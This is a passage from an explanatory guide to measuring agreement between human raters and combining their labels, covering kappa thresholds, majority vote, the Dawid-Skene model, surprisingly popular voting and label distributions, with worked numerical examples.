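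How much weight joint "no" answers deserve also depends on the task. Menzner and Leidner describe raters who disagree over whether an ambiguous drawing shows a rabbit or a duck. Adding elephants and giraffes to the checklist would raise their agreement without making them any better at deciding between rabbit and duck. But for engineers checking an aircraft for a long list of possible defects, agreeing that a defect is absent is a large part of the job. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main measure before seeing the results, and reporting it with the raw agreement, the frequency of each label and at least one alternative measure.

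*BanTMedQA* reports kappa, AC1 (0.894) and PABAK (0.808) together and does not claim high agreement beyond chance. It defends the benchmark by noting that a pair was included only if both raters approved it, so disagreement could only remove pairs. This is a sensible precaution, but the raters hardly ever rejected the same pair, so it is unclear whether the rejected pairs were the bad ones.

### Where the thresholds come from

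Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed the best-known scale for interpreting kappa in 1977. They called values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out, but still thought them a useful guide.

The cut-offs of 0.67 and 0.80 come from Krippendorff's 1980 book on content analysis (the systematic coding of texts). Krippendorff treated data that scored above 0.80 as reliable, and allowed only tentative conclusions from data that scored between 0.67 and 0.80. Jean Carletta passed the rule on to computational linguists in an influential 1996 article, and many of them came to treat it as a target. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff had been very cautious about the 0.67 boundary, and by 2004 considered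 even 0.80 "a pretty low standard".

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) lists several of these rules, including one under which any value from 0.40 to 0.75 is fair to good. A value of 0.70 is "substantial", "fair to good" or enough for tentative conclusions, depending on the rule. James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing among agreement measures, that no set of thresholds is universally accepted.

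None of the cut-offs corresponds to a known share of correct labels. They are also not enough to establish how reliable the data are, because the measured value depends on more than the raters' consistency. A small sample may give 0.78 with a margin of error of 0.05, so the true value could be on either side of the cut-off. A study with few raters may overestimate agreement, because a few people often don't use the whole range of labels. Switching measures can also change how the agreement is classified. Set 2's AC1 of 0.89 would be "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale, although the radiology review warns against applying that scale to AC1.

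Thresholds also assume a proper test, which for Krippendorff requires at least three raters working independently under instructions fixed in advance. Agreement reached after discussion, like the final figure of 1 in the Quine project, doesn't meet these requirements.

High agreement may not even show that the labels are fit for training a program. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which programs learned well from quite unreliable labels when the disagreements were random. When the disagreements followed a pattern, programs could learn that pattern, and they performed badly even when agreement was high.

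### One number for many items

Kappa and alpha describe a whole data set, and the same value can arise in very different ways. The ten disagreements in set 1 could be careless slips on 100 easy items. But the table would look the same if 80 items were easy and the other 20 were so contested that both raters in effect answered at random, matching on about ten of them by chance. Artstein warns in a handbook chapter that an overall coefficient can hide differences in difficulty between items, as well as differences between raters.

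An agreement score describes one item. Researchers can put that score into the kappa formula, but the result depends on the other items in the data set. For example, nine "true" labels and one "false" give a pairwise agreement of 0.8. If half of all labels in the data set are "true", the agreement expected by chance (Pe) is 0.5 and the item's value is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If 90% are "true", Pe is 0.82 and the same ten labels give −0.11. Menzner and Leidner therefore treat such values as diagnostics relative to the data set, not as independent estimates of reliability.

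### Agreement without correctness, and the reverse

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, connect reliability with random error and validity with systematic error. Random errors make raters differ, which lowers kappa. Errors that all the raters share, like the one about road repairs, do not lower it, and AI models can share errors too. If 20 of the 45 items in set 1 that both raters marked "yes" should have been "no", at least a fifth of the labels would be wrong, but kappa would still be 0.80.

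Chehbouni and colleagues see a similar risk in how researchers validate AI judges. Researchers mostly check whether a judge's scores correlate with human ratings, but if those ratings capture the wrong thing, a judge that reproduces them will too. It may also be unclear whether the judge and the human raters are assessing the same quality. SummEval, a popular benchmark, includes human ratings of how fluent summaries are. Three papers used it to test AI judges on fluency. In one, the judge received the original definition of fluency with irrelevant material added. In another it received a new definition, and in the third it received none.

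Labels can be mostly accurate even when kappa is low. If 95% of a set of claims are true, two raters who answer "true" at random 95% of the time will both call 90.25% of the claims true, and 95% of those shared answers will be right. Both raters therefore label at least 85.7% of the claims correctly, but their expected kappa is zero and their labels are useless for finding the false claims.

A better reason for using labels with low agreement is that averaging them cancels out some individual error, though not errors that all the raters share. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), people graded answers from 0 to 4, and alpha for a single person's grade was only 0.571, well below Krippendorff's lower cut-off. The study used the average grade of a panel, which had a reliability of 0.802. If one rater's reliability is r, the standard formula for the reliability of the average of k raters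 is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), which gives a similar figure, 0.80, for three raters at 0.571.

Raters with different leanings may agree less often, but their agreement may deserve more trust. Artstein and Poesio imagine an investor with two advisers, an optimist who tends to say "buy" and a pessimist who tends to say "sell". They will agree less often than two like-minded advisers, but when both say "buy", the investor has better reason to trust the advice.

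### Agreement as a quality check, and some alternatives

Harvey and colleagues studied how much labelling teams rely on agreement between raters by reviewing 132 publications and interviewing ten researchers in North America who had worked on such teams. Seven of the ten had calculated agreement. Most of those who managed projects aimed for high agreement, though four interviewees acknowledged that it need not mean the labels are correct. They felt they needed a high score for outsiders to accept their data. One described a gap between what reviewers will accept and what researchers ought to do. Ten people chosen for their varied experience can't show how common this is, but the literature review also found that teams relied heavily on agreement.

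Trying to raise agreement can make the labels worse. One interviewee's team was marking gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, where interruptions made it hard to decide whether an exchange should count once or three times. The team chose to label longer passages because this would raise agreement. As a result, a remark that a lawyer repeated three times counted only once, even though the repetition may be what influences a jury.

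One alternative is retest reliability, a rater's consistency when labelling the same items twice. Suppose two people each repeat their own answers on 90% of items but match each other on only 70%. If occasional slips were the only cause of disagreement, they should match each other about 90% of the time, so most of the gap must come from stable differences in how they read the items or what they think. If they also repeated their own answers only 70% of the time, inconsistency alone could explain the disagreement. For a question such as whether a toll is fair, people who disagree with one another but consistently repeat their own answers give good data about their opinions.

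Researchers rarely test whether raters give the same answer when they label the same item again. Harvey and colleagues cite a count by Abercrombie and colleagues (2025), who found retest reliability in just 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics. One interviewee doubted that anyone had ever measured it. There is no settled rule for how long to wait before the second round. Another interviewee noted that raters' understanding of a concept changes as they work, so a changed answer may be an improvement. Consistent answers can also be wrong, because a rater can make the same mistake both times.

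Checking validity requires evidence beyond the raters' agreement. Eight of the ten interviewees informally looked through some of the labels to see if they seemed right, but didn't publish what they found. Harvey and colleagues recommend reporting these checks. One team had people who knew the relevant theories rate each category for clarity and fit with the theory. Another check is to see whether the labels contain information they shouldn't. Harvey and colleagues cite Mor Geva, Yoav Goldberg and Jonathan Berant (2019), who found that a program could predict which person had produced particular examples in widely used language-understanding datasets, which means the datasets partly reflected the habits of the people who made them.

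## Combining labels into one answer

Most projects need a single answer for each item, regardless of how well the raters agree. They usually get it by majority vote, which is easy to apply and requires no information about the raters.

### When majority vote is the best rule

A majority vote counts every rater equally, which makes sense if the raters are equally good. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) worked out when no other rule could do better than majority vote. They compared it with an ideal rule that uses the raters' true error rates and the true share of items with each answer, which are usually unknown.

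In their simplest case, an odd number of raters answer yes/no questions and make errors independently. They all have the same error rate, which is below 50% and does not depend on whether the right answer is "yes" or "no". Majority vote then matches the ideal rule on every item, provided that the share of items whose right answer is "yes" lies between the error rate and one minus the error rate. If raters are wrong 20% of the time, voting is optimal as long as between 20% and 80% of the statements are true. (Condorcet's jury theorem adds that with enough such raters, the majority is almost certain to be right when the two answers are equally likely beforehand.)

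Outside that range, a narrow majority can be weaker evidence than the background rate. Suppose 90% of statements are true, so the odds of "true" start at 9 to 1, and two of three raters call a statement false. If each rater is right 80% of the time, each vote changes the odds by a factor of 4 (0.8/0.2). One "true" and one "false" cancel out, and the remaining "false" reduces the odds to 9 to 4. The statement is still 69% likely to be true despite the majority vote.

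When raters differ in skill, the best rule is a weighted vote. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1981 that if both answers are equally common, a rater who is right with probability p should get a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). That is about 2.20 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time, so it takes six of the weaker raters to outvote the stronger one. However, p is hard to estimate without an answer key.

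### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated the right answers and the raters' error rates together, using only the labels. In one of their examples, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery, as Walter and Irwig recount in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (1988).

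The model assumes that each item has one true label, which nobody observes. Each rater has an error table, which gives the probability of each label they might choose for each possible true label. A rater who is inclined to believe whatever they read might have this one:

| | Rater says "true" | Rater says "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Statement is true | 95% | 5% |
| Statement is false | 40% | 60% |

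A table holds more information than a single accuracy figure. Suppose this table describes each of three raters, true and false statements are equally common, and the raters vote two to one for "true". The probability that the statement is true is only 32%, because these raters often say "true" about false statements but hardly ever say "false" about true ones.

The last assumption is conditional independence. Once the true label is fixed, one rater's label gives no further information about another's. Raters may agree often, but only because they are all responding to the same truth. The probability of each possible true label k is then proportional to a simple product:

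P(k | labels) ∝ π(k) × e₁(k, l₁) × e₂(k, l₂) × e₃(k, l₃) × …

Here π(k) is the share of items whose true label is k, and e₁(k, l₁) is the entry in rater 1's error table for giving the label l₁ when the true label is k.

If the tables were known, this formula would give the answers. If the answers were known, counting would give the tables. Since neither is known, the method alternates between them:

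1. Make a first guess at each item's true label, usually from the majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as the truth, and count how often each rater gives each label for each true label. This gives the error tables and the shares π.
3. Use the formula to recalculate the probability of each true label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For example, in one update at step 3, "yes" and "no" might be equally common, while a rater who is right 90% of the time says "yes" and two raters who are each right 60% of the time say "no".

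"Yes": 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072

"No": 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018

The probability of "yes" is 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018) = 0.80, so the minority's answer is chosen. In the next round of counting, this item counts as 0.8 of a "yes" item and 0.2 of a "no" item. The first rater gets credit for 0.8 of a correct answer, and the other two get 0.2 each.

Dawid and Skene described the procedure as "slow but sure". Each round fits the labels at least as well as the one before, but the procedure can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall, so the result can depend on the first guess.

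### Three readers and 1,692 X-rays

Walter and Irwig applied the method to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers independently recorded whether each man had thickening of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. There was no biopsy or other verified answer.

The model estimated that 5.4% of the men had thickening. The readers rarely saw thickening that wasn't there (1.1%, 3.5% and 1.0% of the time), but they missed 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1% of real cases. Putting these estimates into the formula gives each man's probability of having the condition:

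| Who saw thickening | Men | Probability of thickening |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,513 | 0.1% |
| Only reader 1 | 23 | 27% |
| Only reader 2 | 59 | 6% |
| Only reader 3 | 21 | 27% |
| Two or three readers | 76 | About 95% or higher |

The model and the majority vote give identical answers if each man gets his more probable label, but they differ in how they treat doubtful cases. The vote treats all 103 men with a single positive reading as healthy, while under the model a man flagged only by reader 1 may well deserve another look. Judged against the majority vote, the readers would have miss rates of 14.5%, 25.0% and 15.8%. These are lower than the model's estimates, partly because each reader helped to form the majority.

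These estimates are rough, despite the large number of X-rays. Few of the men had the condition, so the standard errors of the miss rates are between 11 and 17 percentage points.

Dawid-Skene helps more when some raters are very bad. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with twelve raters, two of whom were wrong more often than right. With five labels per item, majority vote recovered 87.3% of the true labels and Dawid-Skene 94.4%. Replacing the two bad raters with mediocre ones reduced the advantage to between 3.0 and 3.5 points. This makes sense because a reliably wrong rater's labels are informative once their error table is known, whereas majority vote just counts the wrong answers. With AI agents as raters, however, *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) found Dawid-Skene significantly less accurate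 than majority vote on two of four benchmarks.

### How many raters are enough

Whether labels alone can reveal how often raters are wrong depends on how many unknown numbers there are and how many numbers the data supply.

With one rater and yes/no labels, there are three unknowns: the share of items that are really "yes" and the rater's two error rates. The data provide only one number, the share of items the rater labels "yes". If that share is 40%, the rater could be perfect and 40% of the items really "yes", or only 20% could be "yes", with the rater labeling all of those correctly but also labeling a quarter of the rest "yes".

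With two raters, there are five unknowns but only three independent numbers in the data. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) gives an example in which both raters say "yes" to 31% of items, both say "no" to 31%, and each of the two kinds of disagreement makes up 19%. If half the items are really "yes", these figures fit raters who are right 80% and 70% of the time exactly as well as raters who are right 90% and 65% of the time. Labelling more items would not show which pair is correct, because both pairs produce the same four percentages.

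With three raters, the data supply seven numbers for seven unknowns. A simplified case shows why this works. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common and each rater is equally accurate on both. Let g be a rater's accuracy minus their error rate, so g is 0.8 for someone who is right 90% of the time. Two raters agree with probability (1 + g₁g₂)/2, so their rate of agreement reveals the product g₁g₂ but neither factor. A third rater adds two more products, and now the factors can be separated:

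g₁² = (g₁g₂ × g₁g₃) / g₂g₃

If the three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of items, the products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then g₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so g₁ is 0.8 and rater 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the other two raters. When "yes" and "no" are not equally common, pairwise agreement is not enough, and the calculation also needs the pattern of all three labels together. Dawid and Skene did not prove these results. According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), proofs for the general model came later, from work on such three-way patterns.

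All three raters have to be informative. A rater who answers at random has a g of zero and adds no information, no matter how many items they label.

Two raters can be enough if the items fall into two groups with different shares of "yes". Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed this in 1980, using two skin tests for tuberculosis given in two populations. There are six unknowns (four error rates and two shares), and each group supplies three numbers. Consider again the two raters who might be 80% and 70% accurate, or 90% and 65%. Suppose 50% of the items in the first group are really "yes", and 80% in the second. Raters who are 80% and 70% accurate would say "yes" more often in the second group, by 18 and 12 percentage points. For raters who are 90% and 65% accurate, the increases would be 24 and 9 points. The ratio of the two increases therefore shows which pair is right, even if nobody knows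 how many items in the second group are "yes".

The groups must differ substantially, since a small difference makes the estimates unstable. The raters must also have the same error rates in both groups, which is often doubtful. For example, Walter and Irwig mention a study of the parasitic disease schistosomiasis whose author expected infections to be heavier, and so easier to detect, where the disease was more common.

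### Which answer is which

Even with enough raters, two solutions fit the labels equally well. Suppose 30% of statements are true and three raters are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Swapping the meaning of the hidden labels gives a second solution, in which 70% of statements are true and the same raters are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Every pattern of labels is exactly as likely under the second solution as under the first, so we can't tell from the data whether the raters are mostly right or mostly wrong.

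The fix is to assume that the raters are mostly right. Hanada and Futami require at least one named rater to say "yes" more often when the answer is "yes" than when it is "no". *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) starts from error tables in which nearly every label is correct, so the procedure tends to settle on the solution with good raters. Starting from the majority vote has a similar effect. This assumption is usually reasonable for a whole data set but less safe for a set of popular misconceptions, where the majority may be wrong more often than right.

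The problem becomes worse when the model also allows items to differ in difficulty. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, used a family of models from the theory of school tests. In the simplest, the probability of a correct label depends on the rater's ability θ minus the item's difficulty β:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

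In these models, a rater whose ability equals a question's difficulty is right half the time, and a less able rater is usually wrong. On six data sets with known answers, the models were more stable than most alternatives, but the best method depended on the data set.

In a model like this, a nine-to-one vote that the toll's revenue went to road repairs may mean that the statement is true and easy, or that it is false and so hard that nearly everyone gets it wrong. Within the labels, only the dissenter's unusually good record on other items favours the second explanation. Wullschleger and colleagues start from the majority vote, which favours the first.

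### When raters share a bias

Conditional independence is the assumption most likely to fail on contested questions. Raters who read the same newspaper or trained at the same hospital tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara label 100 claims about how the city spent its money, and 50 of the claims are true. Ann and Ben both rely on the announcement from the day the toll opened, so their labels always match. They each get 70 right and mislabel 15 true claims and 15 false ones. Cara has read the accounts and labels all 100 correctly.

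| | Real accuracy | Accuracy according to Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 70% | 100% |
| Ben | 70% | 100% |
| Cara | 100% | 70% |

The model wrongly takes Ann and Ben's answers as the truth instead of Cara's, and a better first guess would not fix this. If Cara's answers are the truth, Ann and Ben are each 70% accurate. Raters that accurate who err independently should disagree with each other on 42% of claims (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), but Ann and Ben never disagree. If Ann and Ben's answers are the truth, every pattern in the labels matches the model's predictions. The wrong solution therefore fits the data much better than the right one, and more claims of the same kind would only increase the model's confidence in it.

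Walter and Irwig warn in their review that when raters' errors are correlated, the method usually underestimates error rates, and a rater who seems unskilled may be the one who doesn't share the others' mistakes. In their own X-ray data, reader 2 had the highest estimated error rates, but they note that readers 1 and 3 may have been making the same errors.

With three raters, the model uses up all the information in the labels, so none is left for checking independence. With four or more, a researcher can compare the observed patterns of labels with those the model predicts. Walter and Irwig note that this test may miss dependence, and that a poor fit can have causes other than dependence. In the example above, the model would still fit perfectly after adding seven more people who copied their answers from the same announcement. Checking a few claims against the accounts would be far more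 useful, because it would quickly show that Cara was right.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Another approach is to ask raters both for their own label and for a prediction of how others will answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose picking the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Unlike Dawid-Skene, this rule can work on a single question, because it doesn't need a record of how each rater did on other items.

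Their main example is the statement that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people say yes because Philadelphia is a large, famous city in the state. People who know the right answer tend to know that others will get it wrong, so they expect to be in the minority, while those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them. The average predicted share of "yes" answers is therefore higher than the actual share, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

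Asking people how confident they are does not achieve the same thing. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two imaginary questions whose votes and confidence levels are identical but whose right answers differ. In both, the respondents reason perfectly from what they know:

| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
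| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Share of "yes" predicted by those who say yes | 86% | 50% |
| Share of "yes" predicted by those who say no | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No (right) | Yes (right) |

On each question, 67% of people say yes, so only the predictions distinguish the two questions. That share is below the 81% people predicted for Philadelphia and above the 42% they predicted for Columbia.

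The proof for yes/no questions starts from the fact that an answer gets more votes if it is right than if it is wrong, because some people have evidence for the truth. Each respondent knows how the vote would split in either case but isn't certain which case is real, so each predicts a vote share between the two. The average predicted share for the right answer must therefore be lower than its actual share.

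For this argument to hold, there must be many respondents, and they must share the same background knowledge, hold separate pieces of evidence, know how that evidence would be distributed if each answer were right, and report their predictions honestly. Respondents who find the prediction too hard and write "50%" do little harm, because they only move the result closer to a majority vote. A respondent who wants a particular answer to win could cheat by predicting a low share for it, and Prelec and colleagues suggest payments that reward honest predictions. Questions with more than two answers need a more complicated rule, and *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the idea to ranking several options.

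The rule can't supply knowledge that none of the raters has. Prelec and colleagues claim only that it gives the best answer available from the respondents' evidence. If all ten raters believe the toll paid for road repairs, "true" gets 100% of the vote. No prediction can be higher than that, so the rule can't choose "false", even if "false" is correct.

With one informed dissenter, the rule might work. Suppose the nine raters who believe the announcement predict that 95% will say "true", and the one who has read the accounts predicts 90%. The average prediction is 94.5%, but 90% actually say "true", so the rule correctly picks "false". The vote is also nine to one on the statement that the toll made a surplus, but people might expect only 70% to say "true", in which case the rule correctly picks "true". Predictions can therefore separate two statements with the same vote counts. With only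 ten raters, though, one person's answer can change the result. If the dissenter on road repairs had ticked the wrong box, the rule would have picked "true".

### How well it worked with people

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items with verified or recorded answers. Three groups at MIT and Princeton judged statements about the capitals of the 50 US states, and other people answered 80 general-knowledge questions. Twenty-five dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were malignant, and their judgments were checked against biopsies. Art professionals and students guessed the prices of 90 modern artworks.

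Overall, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. Where respondents also gave their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. It also made 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident, though that difference could be due to chance.

Errors fell by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. On most of the general-knowledge questions, respondents predicted a nearly even split, so their predictions gave the rule little useful information.

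Votes on the artworks go wrong for a different reason. Everyone knows that few artworks sell for more than $30,000, so each person sensibly leans towards a low price, and a vote counts that shared knowledge again for every voter. For a work worth $100,000, a typical professional had a 30% chance of calling it expensive, but the majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

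The size of these gains depends on the choice of questions. Every statement about capitals named the state's most populous city, which encourages the mistake that the rule corrects. The researchers also chose the general-knowledge questions so that the majority would be wrong on about half. The rule would have fewer errors to remove on questions where majorities are usually right. The results are good evidence that the rule can overturn a mistaken majority when some respondents know better, but weaker evidence of how often it would help on an ordinary set of questions.

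### A vote on fairness

All of these methods assume that each item has one right answer, and they will produce one whether or not it exists. Six of ten raters said the toll is fair. Suppose the same ten label a hundred such statements about taxes and charges, and the same six always disagree with the same four because their values differ. Dawid-Skene would treat the majority's answers as the truth. Its error tables for the other four would show high error rates, but these would measure only how often the four disagree with the six.

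*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found this pattern in real labels. The method put most of the probability on "unsafe" and treated legitimate disagreement as annotator incompetence. The algorithm is designed to recover a single true label, so the paper does not call this a failure.

Prelec and colleagues suggest using their rule even on artistic merit and legal disputes, but the proof behind it requires votes to be evidence about which answer is right. Votes on the toll may meet that requirement for the factual part of the question, such as who drives into the centre. If raters predicted on average that 70% would say "fair" and only 60% did, the rule would choose "not fair" as the surprisingly popular answer. But if the raters already agree on all such facts and differ only in what they value, the gap shows only that they overestimate how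 many others find the toll fair.

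## Representing disagreement as a distribution of labels

Voting, Dawid-Skene and the surprisingly popular rule all reduce the raters' labels to one answer per item. Researchers can instead keep the label distribution, which is the share of raters who chose each answer. They call these shares soft labels when they train a model on them, and call a single answer a hard label. A data set can also keep each rater's labels separately, so that anyone can later calculate the shares, the vote or a Dawid-Skene estimate.

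### The case for keeping disagreement

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, dispute seven "myths" about human labelling, including the beliefs that every example has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is bad. Their raters read medical sentences and chose the relation between two marked terms. They all agreed on a sentence that calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed about one saying that, when antibiotics were scarce, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. A reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence does not quite state this. The disagreement shows that the sentence is vague, which a label chosen by vote would hide. Aroyo and Welty also think that more detailed guidelines raise agreement without improving the labels, because raters must make choices they may not believe in, which is nearly the opposite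 of Oortwijn and colleagues' advice.

Plank takes a more moderate position, in which "human label variation" covers only plausible differences between labels and slips of attention still count as errors. Plank urges researchers to release each rater's labels, even if only for a small part of the data, along with background information about the raters where they can do so responsibly.

Perspectivism is the wider view that data sets and models should preserve raters' differing perspectives. Kellert, Kondury and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation*, distinguish a weak version, which keeps the separate labels, from a strong one, which also uses them to train and test models. Some supporters are much more critical of ordinary practice. After reviewing research from seven conferences, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) say the usual idea of ground truth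 rests on a "positivistic fallacy" of treating human disagreement as technical noise.

### Three data sets with many raters

Three or four raters per item are too few to distinguish real disagreement from a couple of mistakes. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) therefore had 50 people rate each of about 500 sentence pairs. Raters used a slider to indicate how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was true. After the researchers removed unreliable raters, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

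If disagreement were only noise around one true answer, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve, perhaps a wide one for a hard pair. The researchers fitted a single curve and a mixture of curves to most of the ratings, then checked which better predicted ten held-back ratings. For 20% of pairs, the mixture included a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight. In one of these pairs, the answer depended on whether swatting something has to be forceful. Most pairs had only one cluster, so the study supports using a single answer for most items and a distribution for the rest.

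Missing context did not seem to explain the divisions. In a follow-up, the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 when raters saw single words to 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with whole paragraphs. Longer texts take more concentration, which could account for some of the increase. But the ratings also formed clearer clusters with sentences than with words, and random inattention should not produce clusters.

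Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, went further with ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels for each of 4,645 items from three existing test sets. For two of the sets, they chose items on which only three of the original five raters had agreed. The new majority differed from the old one on 25% and 32% of these items. (It differed on 11% in the third set, which originally had one label per item.)

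Adding raters sometimes revealed a consensus. Three of the original five raters thought a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new raters said this did not follow. Other items stayed divided. For example, the new raters split 50–50 over whether a person gliding under a huge parachute is "falling to safety".

For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 judgments of 10,000 tiny photographs, about 51 for each. Raters chose among ten categories, such as cat, dog and ship. This data set, CIFAR-10H, differs from the others because each photograph shows something from one of the ten categories. A split between "cat" and "dog" means the picture is hard to make out, not that both answers are right. A distribution can therefore record uncertainty about a fact as well as differences in interpretation,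 and the percentages may look the same in both cases.

### Who was sampled, and who was careless

Both a distribution of labels and a single label chosen by vote depend on whom the researchers asked, but only the distribution shows how close the vote was. Researchers can sample from the population they want to describe and repeat the labelling with different people to check the result.

Nie and colleagues had a new group of 100 raters relabel 200 items from each test set. The two groups' distributions were close, but on the most contested set their majority answers matched only 86% of the time. The share of raters choosing each label was more stable than the majority answer, which can change if a few raters answer differently on a closely split item. The check shows only that the result is stable among crowdworkers who pass the same tests, and other people might have answered differently.

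A second objection is that a distribution does not distinguish real disagreement from careless answers. If one rater in ten picks at random among three options and everyone else gives the same answer, the labels will split about 93%, 3% and 3%, which looks like a small dissenting minority. Collecting more labels from the same people does not remove this effect.

Nie and colleagues screened raters with easy items, on which over 95% of 50 earlier raters had agreed. They could not screen for low agreement on contested items, because disagreement was what they wanted to measure. Raters had to get five easy items right to begin. After some training, about one in ten items was another test, and anyone whose accuracy fell below 75% had to stop. This removes people who are not trying without penalising unusual views on contested items, though it does not catch a careful rater's occasional slip.

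Aroyo and Welty's check is riskier because it might reject the one person who had read the toll's accounts. After setting aside the least clear sentences, they judge a rater to be low quality if the rater consistently disagrees with the crowd and does not generally agree with any other rater.

### Popularity and truth

For contested facts, the main objection is that a popular answer is not necessarily true. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, recalls a livestock competition in which people guessed the weight of an ox. Their average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. People could check the crowd's answer because the ox's weight did not depend on the guesses. There is no such check when one rater reads a message as "gratitude" and two read it as "approval", and being outnumbered does not make the one rater wrong.

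Aroyo and Welty deny that there is an independent truth to miss. They claim that, outside mathematics, truth is "entirely relative" and most closely related to agreement and consensus. This seems clearly wrong about where the toll's revenue went. They also refer to mistakes by the crowd in their own study, and it is hard to see how the crowd could be mistaken if consensus were the truth.

A distribution of labels can be treated as only a record of what raters think. "90% true, 10% false" correctly describes the raters' views about road repairs, even though the 90% are wrong. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) call the distribution the correct thing for a program to learn "when annotators legitimately disagree", but someone still has to decide which disagreements are legitimate.

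### Telling error from variation

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate errors from legitimate differences by asking raters to judge the reasons for each label. Four raters labelled 500 sentence pairs, with more than one label per pair allowed, and explained their labels. In a second round, they judged all the reasons. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who gave it still accepted their own reason for it. Chew and colleagues later analysed these data.

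In one pair, the first sentence says newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says they can cost as much as $5.

| First-round label | Raters who gave it | Second-round judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Does not follow, but does not conflict | 2 | All four accept both reasons |
| Follows | 1 | All four reject the reason, including its writer |
| Contradicts | 1 | The writer and one other reject the reason; two accept it |

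By the researchers' definition, "follows" and "contradicts" are both errors. If the test were what most of the other raters accept, "contradicts" would survive.

Of the 500 items, 188 had at least one wrong label. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers dropped labels whose raters had rejected their own reasons for them, and to 0.69 when they kept only labels whose reasons most of the other raters accepted. The average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50 with the first filter and 1.28 with the second. Much of the original disagreement was therefore error, but some remained after either filter.

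In the second round, raters saw one another's reasons before judging their own, so some may have deferred to the majority. The method also cannot detect a mistake that all the raters share.

Checking reasons is slow; each rater spent about 15 hours on the second round. In tests by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, GPT-4 was the best automatic method for finding the errors but did worse than people. *EVADE* (2025) examines whether language models can both write the explanations and judge them.

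### Measuring the distance between distributions

To test a program that predicts how raters will divide, researchers need a measure of how far its prediction is from the observed shares. Let p be the observed share for each answer and q the predicted share. Three common measures are:

Cross-entropy = −Σ p log q

Jensen-Shannon distance = √(½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)), where m = (p + q)/2

Manhattan distance = Σ |p − q|

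Σ denotes the sum over all answers. Cross-entropy is large when the program gives a low probability to an answer that many raters chose. Jensen-Shannon distance compares each distribution with their average, m. Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between the two distributions' shares.

Suppose 60% of raters call the toll fair and a program predicts 90%. Using natural logarithms:

Cross-entropy = −(0.6 × log 0.9) − (0.4 × log 0.1) = 0.98

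Manhattan distance = |0.6 − 0.9| + |0.4 − 0.1| = 0.60

The average distribution is 75% "fair" and 25% "not fair". The two sums are 0.054 and 0.072, and the Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of their mean, 0.25.

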